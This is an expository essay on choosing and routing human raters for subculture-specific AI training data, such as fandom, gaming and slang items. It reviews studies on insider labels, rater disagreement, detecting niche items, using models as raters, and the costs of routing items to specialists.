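*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) uses people's predictions of how others will answer alongside their own answers. This could help with slang, because a player may know that most people will take a phrase literally, while someone who doesn't know the slang has no reason to expect disagreement. But the player has to realise that the phrase will confuse people, and the experts in Chicago often failed to anticipate such confusion.

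The word "competence" can be misleading. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from ten countries and had ten language models answer the same questions as if from each country. On some topics, models scored higher than the average resident. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this means only that a model's answers were closer to the majority pattern, not that it had better cultural knowledge. A human rater's high score in a mixed pool likewise shows only that the rater's answers are close to the majority pattern.

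### Grouping raters by agreement

A developer can use agreement to sort raters into groups instead of assuming they all share one culture. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters who had labelled some of the same texts, then used a standard clustering method to group raters who agreed with one another. For sentiment labels in Nigerian Pidgin, this sorted 11 raters into groups of three, three and five. The team trained models on each group's labels and combined the models' predictions.

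They collected 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. Clustering was useful in 15 of them, because in the rest the same few people had labelled everything. On 13 of the 15, at least one version of the method outperformed both a model trained on majority votes and models of individual raters. The simplest version, in which the groups' models vote, did so on only seven.

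Grouping raters this way saves computing power, but it is weak evidence that the groups reflect subcultures. Belay and colleagues set the number of groups according to how many labels each text had, which usually meant three, whether the pool contained one shared culture or ten. Raters may also cluster because they are equally strict or equally careless. The team scored every model against majority-vote labels, so a model that preserved a minority's correct reading would have lost points.

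Cultural consensus theory ranks people within a culture they are assumed to share, while clustering sorts people into groups but doesn't rank the groups. Neither method can identify which group understands the material. To do that, a developer needs at least a few questions with known answers, such as where the heroes of *Persona 4* usually meet. If one cluster gets these right and another doesn't, the developer has good reason to trust the first cluster on similar questions, though not on questions about harm.

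### The case for insider labels

A developer who wants to score raters or models needs reference labels. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna and colleagues took theirs from insiders. One argument for this choice is that if the task is to judge what a writer communicated to the intended readers, those readers are the people most likely to know. The other is that insiders are the ones harmed when a filter misses an attack on them or deletes a friendly joke within their community. Goyal and colleagues rely on this second argument when they propose that the people likely to be targeted should determine the reference.

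The two arguments can support choosing different insiders as raters. When share traders jokingly call themselves "autistic", one argument can favor the traders and the other autistic people. The argument from knowledge supports using insiders' labels as the reference only as far as those insiders have the relevant knowledge, which their identity doesn't guarantee. It is strongest for questions such as what a hand sign means or whether a story fits its source, while most of the objections concern questions of harm.

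### Insiders disagree

There may be no single insider view to use as the reference. In *Re-imagining Virtual Communities*, Chance and Chang (2025) asked 12 Black social media users about the reclaimed form of the n-word as part of a study of Black Twitter, an informal network of Black Twitter users. Five said they didn't use the word themselves. Eleven thought members of the group could use it if they chose, and ten thought outsiders never should. They disagreed about whether members should use it in front of outsiders, and about whether it belongs only to African Americans or to the whole African diaspora.

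Twelve people in their twenties can't represent Black Twitter, as Chance and Chang acknowledge, but they are enough to show that a panel of three could easily judge a given use either acceptable or unacceptable. They differed less on meaning. All 12 knew members of the group who used the word, so presumably all would recognise a friendly use, including the five who avoid the word themselves.

Raters who know the subculture may also recognise cues that outsiders would miss. Chance and Chang describe a norm on Black Twitter of replacing a vowel in the word with an asterisk. They suggest that this spelling often marks a friendly use by a member, though they didn't check who had written the tweets they collected. When they changed only the spelling, the asterisk lowered the identity attack score from the filter Detoxify by an average of 30.7%.

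Professional training doesn't remove disagreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, was 0.269 overall and only 0.087 for how clearly a reply conveyed a chatbot's limits. Krippendorff's alpha for that question was −0.203, which indicates less agreement than expected by chance.

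Interviews showed that the gap came from different standards rather than a failure to understand the replies. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply stated that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies to which this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2.

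Jafari and colleagues conclude that further training or discussion wouldn't resolve such disagreements. That is probably right about whether a chatbot *should* state that it is an AI. But the rating scale combined that question in one score with whether a reply *does* state it, which the two would hardly ever disagree about. With only three psychiatrists, one person's unusually strict rule can also lower the whole coefficient.

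This suggests that a developer can answer the objection by asking insiders separately what an item means and whether it is acceptable, and expecting a reference label only for the meaning. For acceptability, the developer can keep the spread of answers or choose a standard openly. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their approach before rating, so that each label comes with the standard behind it. When insiders disagree about meaning too, as two of the raters in *IYKYK* did over the lemonade joke, this approach doesn't work, and the reference label should be "unclear".

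### Insiders may be used to abuse

People who see abuse every evening may stop noticing it. If so, experienced players would understand a message correctly but still call it harmless because everyone talks like that, and the 16-hour rule would select for this tolerance. The rule also excludes someone who quit two years ago because of abuse, although that person may be the best judge of what the abuse does. Yang and colleagues found it hard to recruit women, perhaps because fewer women play, but some may also have left or stayed away because of the chat.

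Yang and colleagues' data on player reports seem to support the objection. They ran their model on a week of *Rainbow Six Siege* chat, set so that about 90% of its flags should be correct. By their figures, about 85% of the players it flagged had not been reported for their chat. This could mean that players tolerate most of the abuse they see.

But the model classifies spam as toxic, and at that setting it caught 67% of spam, 14% of hate and harassment, and 1% of insults. At those rates, spam made up nearly nine in ten of the toxic lines it caught in the labelled chat. Not reporting spam such as "kdjfklsja" is not evidence that a player has become hardened to abuse. Players could also give only one reason for a report, so they may have reported some abusive opponents for how they played instead.

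There is better evidence against the simple version of the objection. When Ubisoft asked active players to label chat, they marked 32% of the lines from *Rainbow Six Siege* as toxic. About a third of those lines were spam, and the sample favoured matches with a lot of chat and matches in which someone had been reported. Even so, these players were clearly willing to call their own game's chat toxic. The two Chicago experts, who knew the violence firsthand, marked far more aggression than the students.

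How tolerant players seem may depend on what a developer asks them. A player who isn't bothered by an insult can still say whether it was one, so a written definition should help. None of this shows whether tolerance grows with experience. Ubisoft could test that by asking people with 16 hours of play, people with 1,000 hours, and people who have quit to explain and rate the same lines. If all three groups explain the lines the same way but the veterans rate them as less harmful, the veterans have a different standard, and Ubisoft would have to decide whether to apply it to new players.

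### Insiders may have interests of their own

Members of a subculture may excuse abuse by their friends or call fair criticism an attack. In the otome fandom, a fan of one character may understand every word of a rival faction's post but still have a side in the dispute. Goyal and colleagues' results show no sign of strong group loyalty, since the African American and LGBTQ pools gave toxicity ratings close to the control pool's. But those raters were judging strangers on news sites, and loyalty should matter more among people who know one another.

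Recruiting from both sides of a dispute is the obvious remedy for raters' loyalties, and it keeps knowledge that neutral strangers would lack. A developer can also test for loyalty by showing raters the same insult with the factions reversed. If raters condemn only one version, their labels on that dispute aren't a sound reference. *Annotators with Attitudes* links raters' politics to their labels, which suggests that outsiders have loyalties too.

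Some insiders will be abusers. In Ubisoft's data, 5.5% of players drew reports from other players about their chat in a single week, and the criteria for recruiting raters didn't cover a player's own record. A panel of three players drawn at random would have about a 15% chance of including at least one player reported that week, but less than a 1% chance of including two or more. A report doesn't prove abuse, and three-person panels would outvote most abusers anyway.

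On a forum devoted to harassing people, most members would be abusers, so using members' labels as the reference would define the abuse as normal. Members still know best what their codes mean, but few would explain the codes honestly to a company that wants to block them. A developer could instead learn the codes from moderators, researchers or people who have left, as the project in Chicago did from former gang members, and ask the people being harassed about the harm.

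These last objections carry less weight for preference labels on fan fiction, where there is usually no victim. Fans can still be partisan. A reader of *The Murderbot Diaries* who longs for Murderbot and Mensah to embrace might choose the embrace over the soap opera despite knowing the books by heart. This reader is competent and would pass a quiz. If asked, the reader would probably admit that the embrace isn't true to the character, so the developer should ask about fidelity and enjoyment separately.

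## Sending items to the right raters

A rater who knows *Persona 4* is useful only if the *Persona 4* items reach that person. Routing means choosing which rater or model labels an item according to what the item requires. For the request about Naoto and Kanji, it could work like this:

1. Detect that the item needs special knowledge. The request mentions two characters and assumes that the reader knows them.
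2. Name the community, here players of *Persona 4*, and perhaps readers of fan fiction too.
3. Match the item with a rater who has passed a short test on the game.
4. Let the rater answer "I do not know this", and pass the item on if that happens.
5. Settle conflicts. If two players disagree about where the group meets, check the game. If they disagree about which scene is more fun, keep both labels.
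6. Record who judged the item, what they had shown they knew, and when.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, mainly on safety labels.

### Detecting items that need special knowledge

The simplest detector is a list of terms, and it makes a lot of mistakes. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, searched Urban Dictionary entries for 118 queer terms and found 3,184 sentences. They read the sentences and found that 1,833 (58%) used the term in an unrelated sense, because words such as "bear", "tea" and "drag" also have everyday meanings. A developer who routed on the list alone would have sent most of these sentences to specialists unnecessarily. A list also misses any item whose difficulty doesn't come from a particular word, as in the food court example.

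Past disagreements between specialists and generalists are a better guide. Patton and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the Chicago tweets labelled so far to predict which of the remaining tweets their experts and students would label differently. After only 50 tweets, it reached an F1 of about 0.55. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of disagreements that get flagged) into one number between 0 and 1. Flagging tweets at random, at the actual rate of disagreement, would have scored about 0.25.

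Fifty tweets take very little expert time, but the model's inputs were nine things that people had tagged by hand in every picture, including hand gestures, handguns and joints. The project had drawn up that list to detect gang violence, so the tags were already likely to be relevant. When the model used the 500 most common words and emojis instead, it needed more than 200 tweets to beat guessing, and then did so only narrowly. Adding the words to the picture tags made its predictions worse, because it learned coincidences from too few examples. A current language model would represent text much better than word counts do, so this isn't a reason to give up on text. But a developer who is new to a fandom has no equivalent of the nine tags, so 0.55 is probably optimistic for them.

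In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for items that need raters from several parts of the world. They reanalysed existing safety datasets and used the World Values Survey to sort raters' countries into four groups, by whether they are traditional or secular and whether they stress survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe, since leaving that group out would change the label to "safe". In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive.

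Some of that 10% is probably due to chance. Suppose only two groups rated an item, with three raters each. If one group votes two to one for "unsafe" and the other votes unanimously for "safe", the item scores about 0.64 on the study's measure, above the cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, the share of sensitive items drops to about 3%.

The team then trained two small language models to tell 485 culturally sensitive comments from 485 that every group considered safe. The better model scored an F1 of 0.72, slightly above the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every comment. The task would be harder with a realistic mix of comments. If one item in ten is sensitive, and a model catches 72% of those and wrongly flags 28% of the rest, only 22% of its flags will be right. Saakyan and colleagues recommend using such models to choose which items people should label first when money is short.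 This is sensible as long as the developer expects most flags to be false alarms.

Most of these items also don't seem to involve raters who are unfamiliar with a subculture. One comment was an angry complaint that the Roman Catholic Church still had not wised up. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive group called it harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive group did. Presumably all of them understood the comment but judged it by different standards. A detector trained on such examples will find clashes of values, but it may miss a coded threat that no group recognises.

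### Matching items with raters

In red-teaming, the developer doesn't need to detect what a conversation is about, because they can decide it in advance. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study at Google DeepMind and Google, gave 225 red-teamers generated instructions that named the rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. The team therefore knew who should rate each conversation. Medical professionals judged attacks on the medical rules, fact-checkers judged those on public debate, and members of the targeted group judged hate speech and stereotypes. A developer could similarly name a game or fandom in the instructions.

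To see whether matching mattered, the team also gave some conversations about demographic groups to people outside the group. Members judged the rule broken in 45% of cases. The figure for non-members is unclear because the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither fits the table's separate figures for hate speech and stereotypes, which are both 41% and so should average 41%. The overall gap is probably closer to five points than to fifteen. It was nine points for hate speech alone (50% against 41%) and not statistically significant for stereotypes.

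Members more often objected when a conversation referred to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Recognising an indirect reference takes knowledge, while objecting to a flattering stereotype mostly depends on the rater's standards. Weidinger and colleagues matched people by race and gender but did not test their knowledge, so their study doesn't show how much knowledge and standards each contributed.

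Some companies now look for subcultural knowledge when hiring raters. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, advertised in 2025 for a tutor (its word for a rater) who specialised in memes. That September, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 generalist tutors and planned to expand its specialist team tenfold. Companies that hire specialists still need to send them the right items. A meme specialist who receives items at random will see few memes, and someone who understands the jokes on one platform may not understand those on an otome forum.

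### When a rater does not know

In 2024, Google moved in the other direction for at least some of its raters. TechCrunch reported in December that contractors rating Gemini's answers through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could previously skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, for instance in coding or mathematics. New instructions told them to stop skipping these prompts, rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the background. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work.

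That is a fair defence if the note stays with the rating and Google uses only the part the rater could judge. Someone who has never played *Persona 4* can still say which scene is better written. But if the rater has to give one overall score and that score goes into an average, the note is lost. Ratings that favour the castle can also lead a company to choose the wrong version of a model, even if it never trains on them.

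Letting raters decline items isn't enough by itself to make the majority vote right. In the invented pool where only one rater in ten knows the game, more than 85% of the outsiders would have to decline before most of the remaining votes were right. Many won't, because a rater who thinks the food court is a mistake doesn't realize they are missing something.

Developers can use the answer "I do not know this" to decide which raters should see an item. If three generalists in ten decline an item, that suggests it needs raters who know the subject, whatever the other seven say. Raters who are paid per label should get the same pay for declining, or they will lose money by being honest.

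Later processing also has to preserve "unsure" answers. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) allows the label "unsure" for tweets that might be about drugs. One of its two scoring methods converts "unsure" to "not opioid-related" so that language models can be compared with word lists, which give only yes or no. That is reasonable for the comparison, but in a safety dataset the same conversion would label as harmless every code that no rater understood.

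### Settling conflicts and keeping records

In *STAR*, two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person with the same kind of background read both explanations and gave a separate rating with reasons. The team kept all three ratings. Weidinger and colleagues found that these arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of siding with one rater.

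The written reasons also showed that some disagreements came from unclear instructions. For example, raters did not know whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule. Knowing more about the targeted group would not answer that question, so such disagreements should go back to whoever writes the rules. Disagreements over what a phrase means should go to someone who knows the community, preferably with a request for an example of its use.

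Items go to an arbitrator only when raters disagree by more than one point, so an item that two raters mislabel in the same way never reaches one. For niche items, a developer could also send a random share of unanimous labels to a specialist.

A useful record of a label includes the rater's test result for the community, any explanation the rater saw, the reason for the label, and the date. With this information, a developer who later discovers that a test was too easy can find the affected labels and collect them again. Few public datasets record this much. Saakyan and colleagues searched the main conferences and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from, and knowledge of a subculture is harder to record than either.

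### Explaining the item to a generalist

A specialist can also write a guide once and let generalists use it to label the items. Whether this saves money depends mainly on how many items come from the same community. Suppose a guide to a game's characters, setting and slang costs $20 to write, and a specialist's label costs $5 more than a generalist's. If the guide makes generalists as good as the specialist, it is the cheaper option once there are at least five items from that game. If each niche item comes from a different game, the specialist is cheaper because every item would need its own $20 guide.

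The assumption that a guide closes the whole gap is optimistic. The guide's writer has to anticipate what outsiders will misunderstand, which insiders often do badly, and a list of facts can't cover every joke. Guides should work best for recurring references, such as the meaning of a tag or who belongs to the Investigation Team.

Training goes further, but even after about two weeks of preparation, the students in the Chicago project marked far fewer tweets as aggressive than the experts did. The experts finished the full set within about 48 hours of receiving it. Specialists may therefore cost less than their hourly rate suggests, because they don't need time to work out what the material means.

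### Using a model instead

A language model has read about far more subcultures than any person, but it may still be unreliable as a specialist rater. *SLAyiNG* tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, on queer slang. Three researchers each rated 250 sentences from 1 to 5 for how well a definition fitted the slang term, and the model rated the same sentences. Agreement between person and model was good on average, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, but 42.5% of the terms fell below the study's thresholds for agreement. The model failed to recognise "anticistamines", a pun on "antihistamines" that refers to hormone therapy for transgender people.

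The 42.5% is less alarming than it sounds. The published percentages fit a total of 127 terms, which would mean about six sentences per term, so one or two odd ratings can make a term fail. The researchers' plan seems about right. The model removes the many sentences that don't use a term in its queer sense, people label the rest, and raters from the community, screened for familiarity with the slang, later check a sample.

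More recent tests still find gaps. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 new Chinese expressions, many of them from fan-run wikis. GPT-5.1 got 50.9% right, and Kimi K2.5, the best model, got 67.7%. The gap was wider on Latin-letter abbreviations of Chinese phrases, where GPT-5.1 got 47.4% and Kimi K2.5 got 76.6%. Developers should therefore choose a model for each community, as they would a human rater, instead of assuming that the best general model is also the best at slang.

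Defining a word in isolation is harder than most labelling, because a rater normally sees the word in use. GPT-5.1 could define only 54.9% of the expressions, but when given four sentences, it picked the one that used the expression in its new sense 96.5% of the time. But the other three sentences all used the ordinary meaning, so a model could pick the odd one out without knowing the slang. Zhao and colleagues ran both models without their reasoning mode, and both are now old, so current models probably do better.

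Adding a few worked examples to the prompt produced correct definitions for a substantial share of 1,058 expressions that three leading models had all failed to define, though a noticeable number of errors remained. To test which information matters, Denitto and Savoldi asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open models to define queer terms with and without an example sentence, and with and without being told that the term was queer slang. A developer could run the same comparison on another community's terms to see whether naming the community in the prompt helps.

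Knowing what an item means is not enough to judge whether it is harmful. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading models from April 2026 on 354 memes. Several struggled to tell harmful memes from harmless ones, and Kimi K2.6 did only slightly better than chance. The reference labels counted anything with the potential to cause harm as harmful, so some of these errors may reflect a different standard. Models are also poor at imitating other people's standards. Saakyan and colleagues asked four small models to predict how each of the four cultural groups in their study would judge an item. On the dataset that covered all four groups, none of the models consistently did better than answering "unsafe" every time.

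### Testing whether a model can replace people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human raters. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The developer sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. Because people cost more, the test deducts 10 to 20 percentage points from the person's score. If the model still scores significantly higher, it wins that comparison. The developer repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

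On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed the test. None passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations and which is the closest of the ten to preference data. That may be a coincidence, since MT-Bench had only three experts and 120 items, too few for the test to detect a modest advantage.

The test is weak for niche items because it judges a model by its agreement with the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under the test always gives the raters' majority answer. Suppose three outsiders label 50 *Persona 4* pairs and wrongly choose the castle every time. A model that correctly chooses the food court every time agrees with none of them and loses every comparison, while a model that always chooses the castle passes with a perfect score.

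The remedy is to run the test with specialists, on items from their own community. If 3% of all items are niche, a general sample of 100 will include about three, and a model could get all three wrong and still pass easily.

### What routing costs

Developers rarely have the money to send every item to specialists. In *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, Gandhi and Strubell (2026) propose a way to divide a fixed budget, which they designed for marking names and relationships in text. The developer splits the task into parts, has experts label a small sample, and measures how well each available person or model does each part. The developer then assigns each part to the cheapest person or model that meets a minimum standard. If the total cost is still too high, a strong labeller teaches a cheaper one.

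Splitting the task would suit fan fiction well. A generalist or a model could judge the prose while a *Persona 4* player answers only whether the scene fits the game, which takes less of the player's time. The teaching step is riskier because the procedure compares its options on the assumption that a cheap labeller will end up as good as its teacher. The Chicago students did not become as good as their teachers.

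*CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such decisions as it runs. Models label everything first, and people then label the items on which the system is least confident. In one test, on posts about disasters, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 89.4% over 11 rounds at a total cost of $12.43. Three of those rounds sent 5% of the posts each to people, and together they accounted for $8.10 of the cost and 8.5 points of the improvement. This suggests that more than half of the posts sent to people had the wrong label, so low confidence was a good sign of error. It's a much worse sign of misreadings, because a model that has not learned a phrase's double meaning can be very confident in the ordinary one.

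An invented example shows what routing might cost for a preference dataset. A developer has 10,000 items, of which 300 are niche. Generalists cost $1 per label and are right on 75% of everyday items but only 27% of niche ones. Specialists cost $6 per label and are right on 90% of niche items and 75% of everyday ones. The detector has a recall of 80%, so it finds 240 of the 300 niche items. Its precision is 40%, so it flags 600 items, including 360 everyday ones.

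| Items | Number | Labelled by | Cost | Right without routing | Right with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche, flagged | 240 | Specialists | $1,440 | 65 | 216 |
| Everyday, flagged | 360 | Specialists | $2,160 | 270 | 270 |
| Niche, missed | 60 | Generalists | $60 | 16 | 16 |
| Everyday, not flagged | 9,340 | Generalists | $9,340 | 7,005 | 7,005 |
| Total | 10,000 | | $13,000 | 7,356 | 7,507 |

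Labeling with generalists alone would cost $10,000. Routing items to the right raters adds $3,000 and corrects about 151 labels, at roughly $20 each. Accuracy on niche items rises from 27% to 77%, but overall accuracy rises only from 73.6% to 75.1%.

The price of a correction is the extra cost of a specialist divided by the product of the detector's precision and the gain in accuracy, or $5 / (0.4 × 0.63), which is about $20. Recall affects how many labels get corrected but not the price of each correction. If precision were 10%, each correction would cost $79. If precision stayed at 40% but generalists were right on 60% of niche items, each would cost $42. False alarms account for most of the extra spending, so a cheap second check is worth having. If a $1 look at each flagged item removed every false alarm, the price would fall to about $12.

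The developer could instead spend the $3,000 on two more generalist labels for each of 1,500 randomly chosen items and take a majority vote. If errors on everyday items are independent, accuracy rises from 75% to 84% on those items and falls from 27% to 18% on niche ones. The net gain is about 132 corrected labels at $23 each, almost as cheap per correction as routing. A developer who looks only at total accuracy would therefore have little reason to prefer specialists. The argument for specialists is that the 219 niche errors mostly lean the same way, so they don't cancel out as scattered errors largely do when a reward model trains on thousands of pairs.

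These prices leave out the cost of finding and testing specialists, which could easily determine whether routing is worth the money. Suppose that costs $50 per community. If the 240 items come from five large fandoms, it adds $250. If they come from 80 small ones, with three items each, it adds $4,000 and raises the price of a correction to about $46. Routing is therefore worth paying for with *Pokémon*, but not with a game that has a few hundred players, unless a mistake there could get someone hurt.

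### New, changing and tiny communities

The 60 niche items that the detector missed are hard to find afterwards because they are spread among 9,400 unflagged items. A random check of 500 would include about three, and the person checking might not recognise them. Many of the 60 will probably come from communities absent from the detector's training data.

A developer can test for this weakness without knowing which communities are missing. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* tested whether models could recognise tweets about opioids from context alone by replacing the real slang with made-up terms. A developer could likewise replace the slang in known niche items with invented words and count how many the detector still flags.

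Slang also changes faster than the tools for detecting it. Denitto and Savoldi took 26 of the 118 terms in their list from one online glossary, which had closed by the end of July 2026, before they presented their paper. Specialists need retesting too, since someone who left a game two years ago may know only its old jokes. But an old message still means what its readers understood at the time, so raters should see when the text was written, and the developer shouldn't discard an old label just because the slang has changed.

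Detailed records about raters create a privacy problem in small communities. Saakyan and colleagues warn that the more data researchers collect about raters, the easier they are to identify. A rater's age, country and gender may fit thousands of people, but probably only one of them also plays a particular obscure game at a high level. Publishing a code number and a test result is safer than publishing the facts that qualified the person.

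Writers' privacy needs protection as well. The Chicago experts recognised some of the people in the pictures, which improved their labels, but a rater who is one of the few active members of a small fandom may also recognise who wrote a private conversation about it. The developer should remove names and personal details before sending the conversation to a rater, and ask for the user's consent if it would still identify the writer.

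Suitable raters can also be hard to recruit. Even with Google's resources, Weidinger and colleagues could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. For a tiny fandom, the only available raters may be two friends with the same opinions, so their agreement would be little evidence that a label is right.

Developers can't reasonably hire members of some subcultures. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of the vocabulary of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the misogynist "incel" movement, instead used doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in extremist groups. On trial samples of 50 words, their judgments of whether a word belonged to the group's language agreed well with those of one of the study's authors (Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and 0.79). After that, only one researcher judged the words for each community, so nobody would have caught a personal blind spot.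 The researchers also only had to recognise a group's words, which is easier than judging what a member meant by them.

If no suitable rater exists, the developer can leave the flagged items out of the training data. In the invented example, dropping all 600 would save $600 and remove about 175 wrong niche labels. The reward model would then rely on what it had learned from other requests, which may well be better than learning that the food court is a mistake. Dropping items is a worse choice for safety labels, because a filter trained without coded threats is unlikely to recognise one later.
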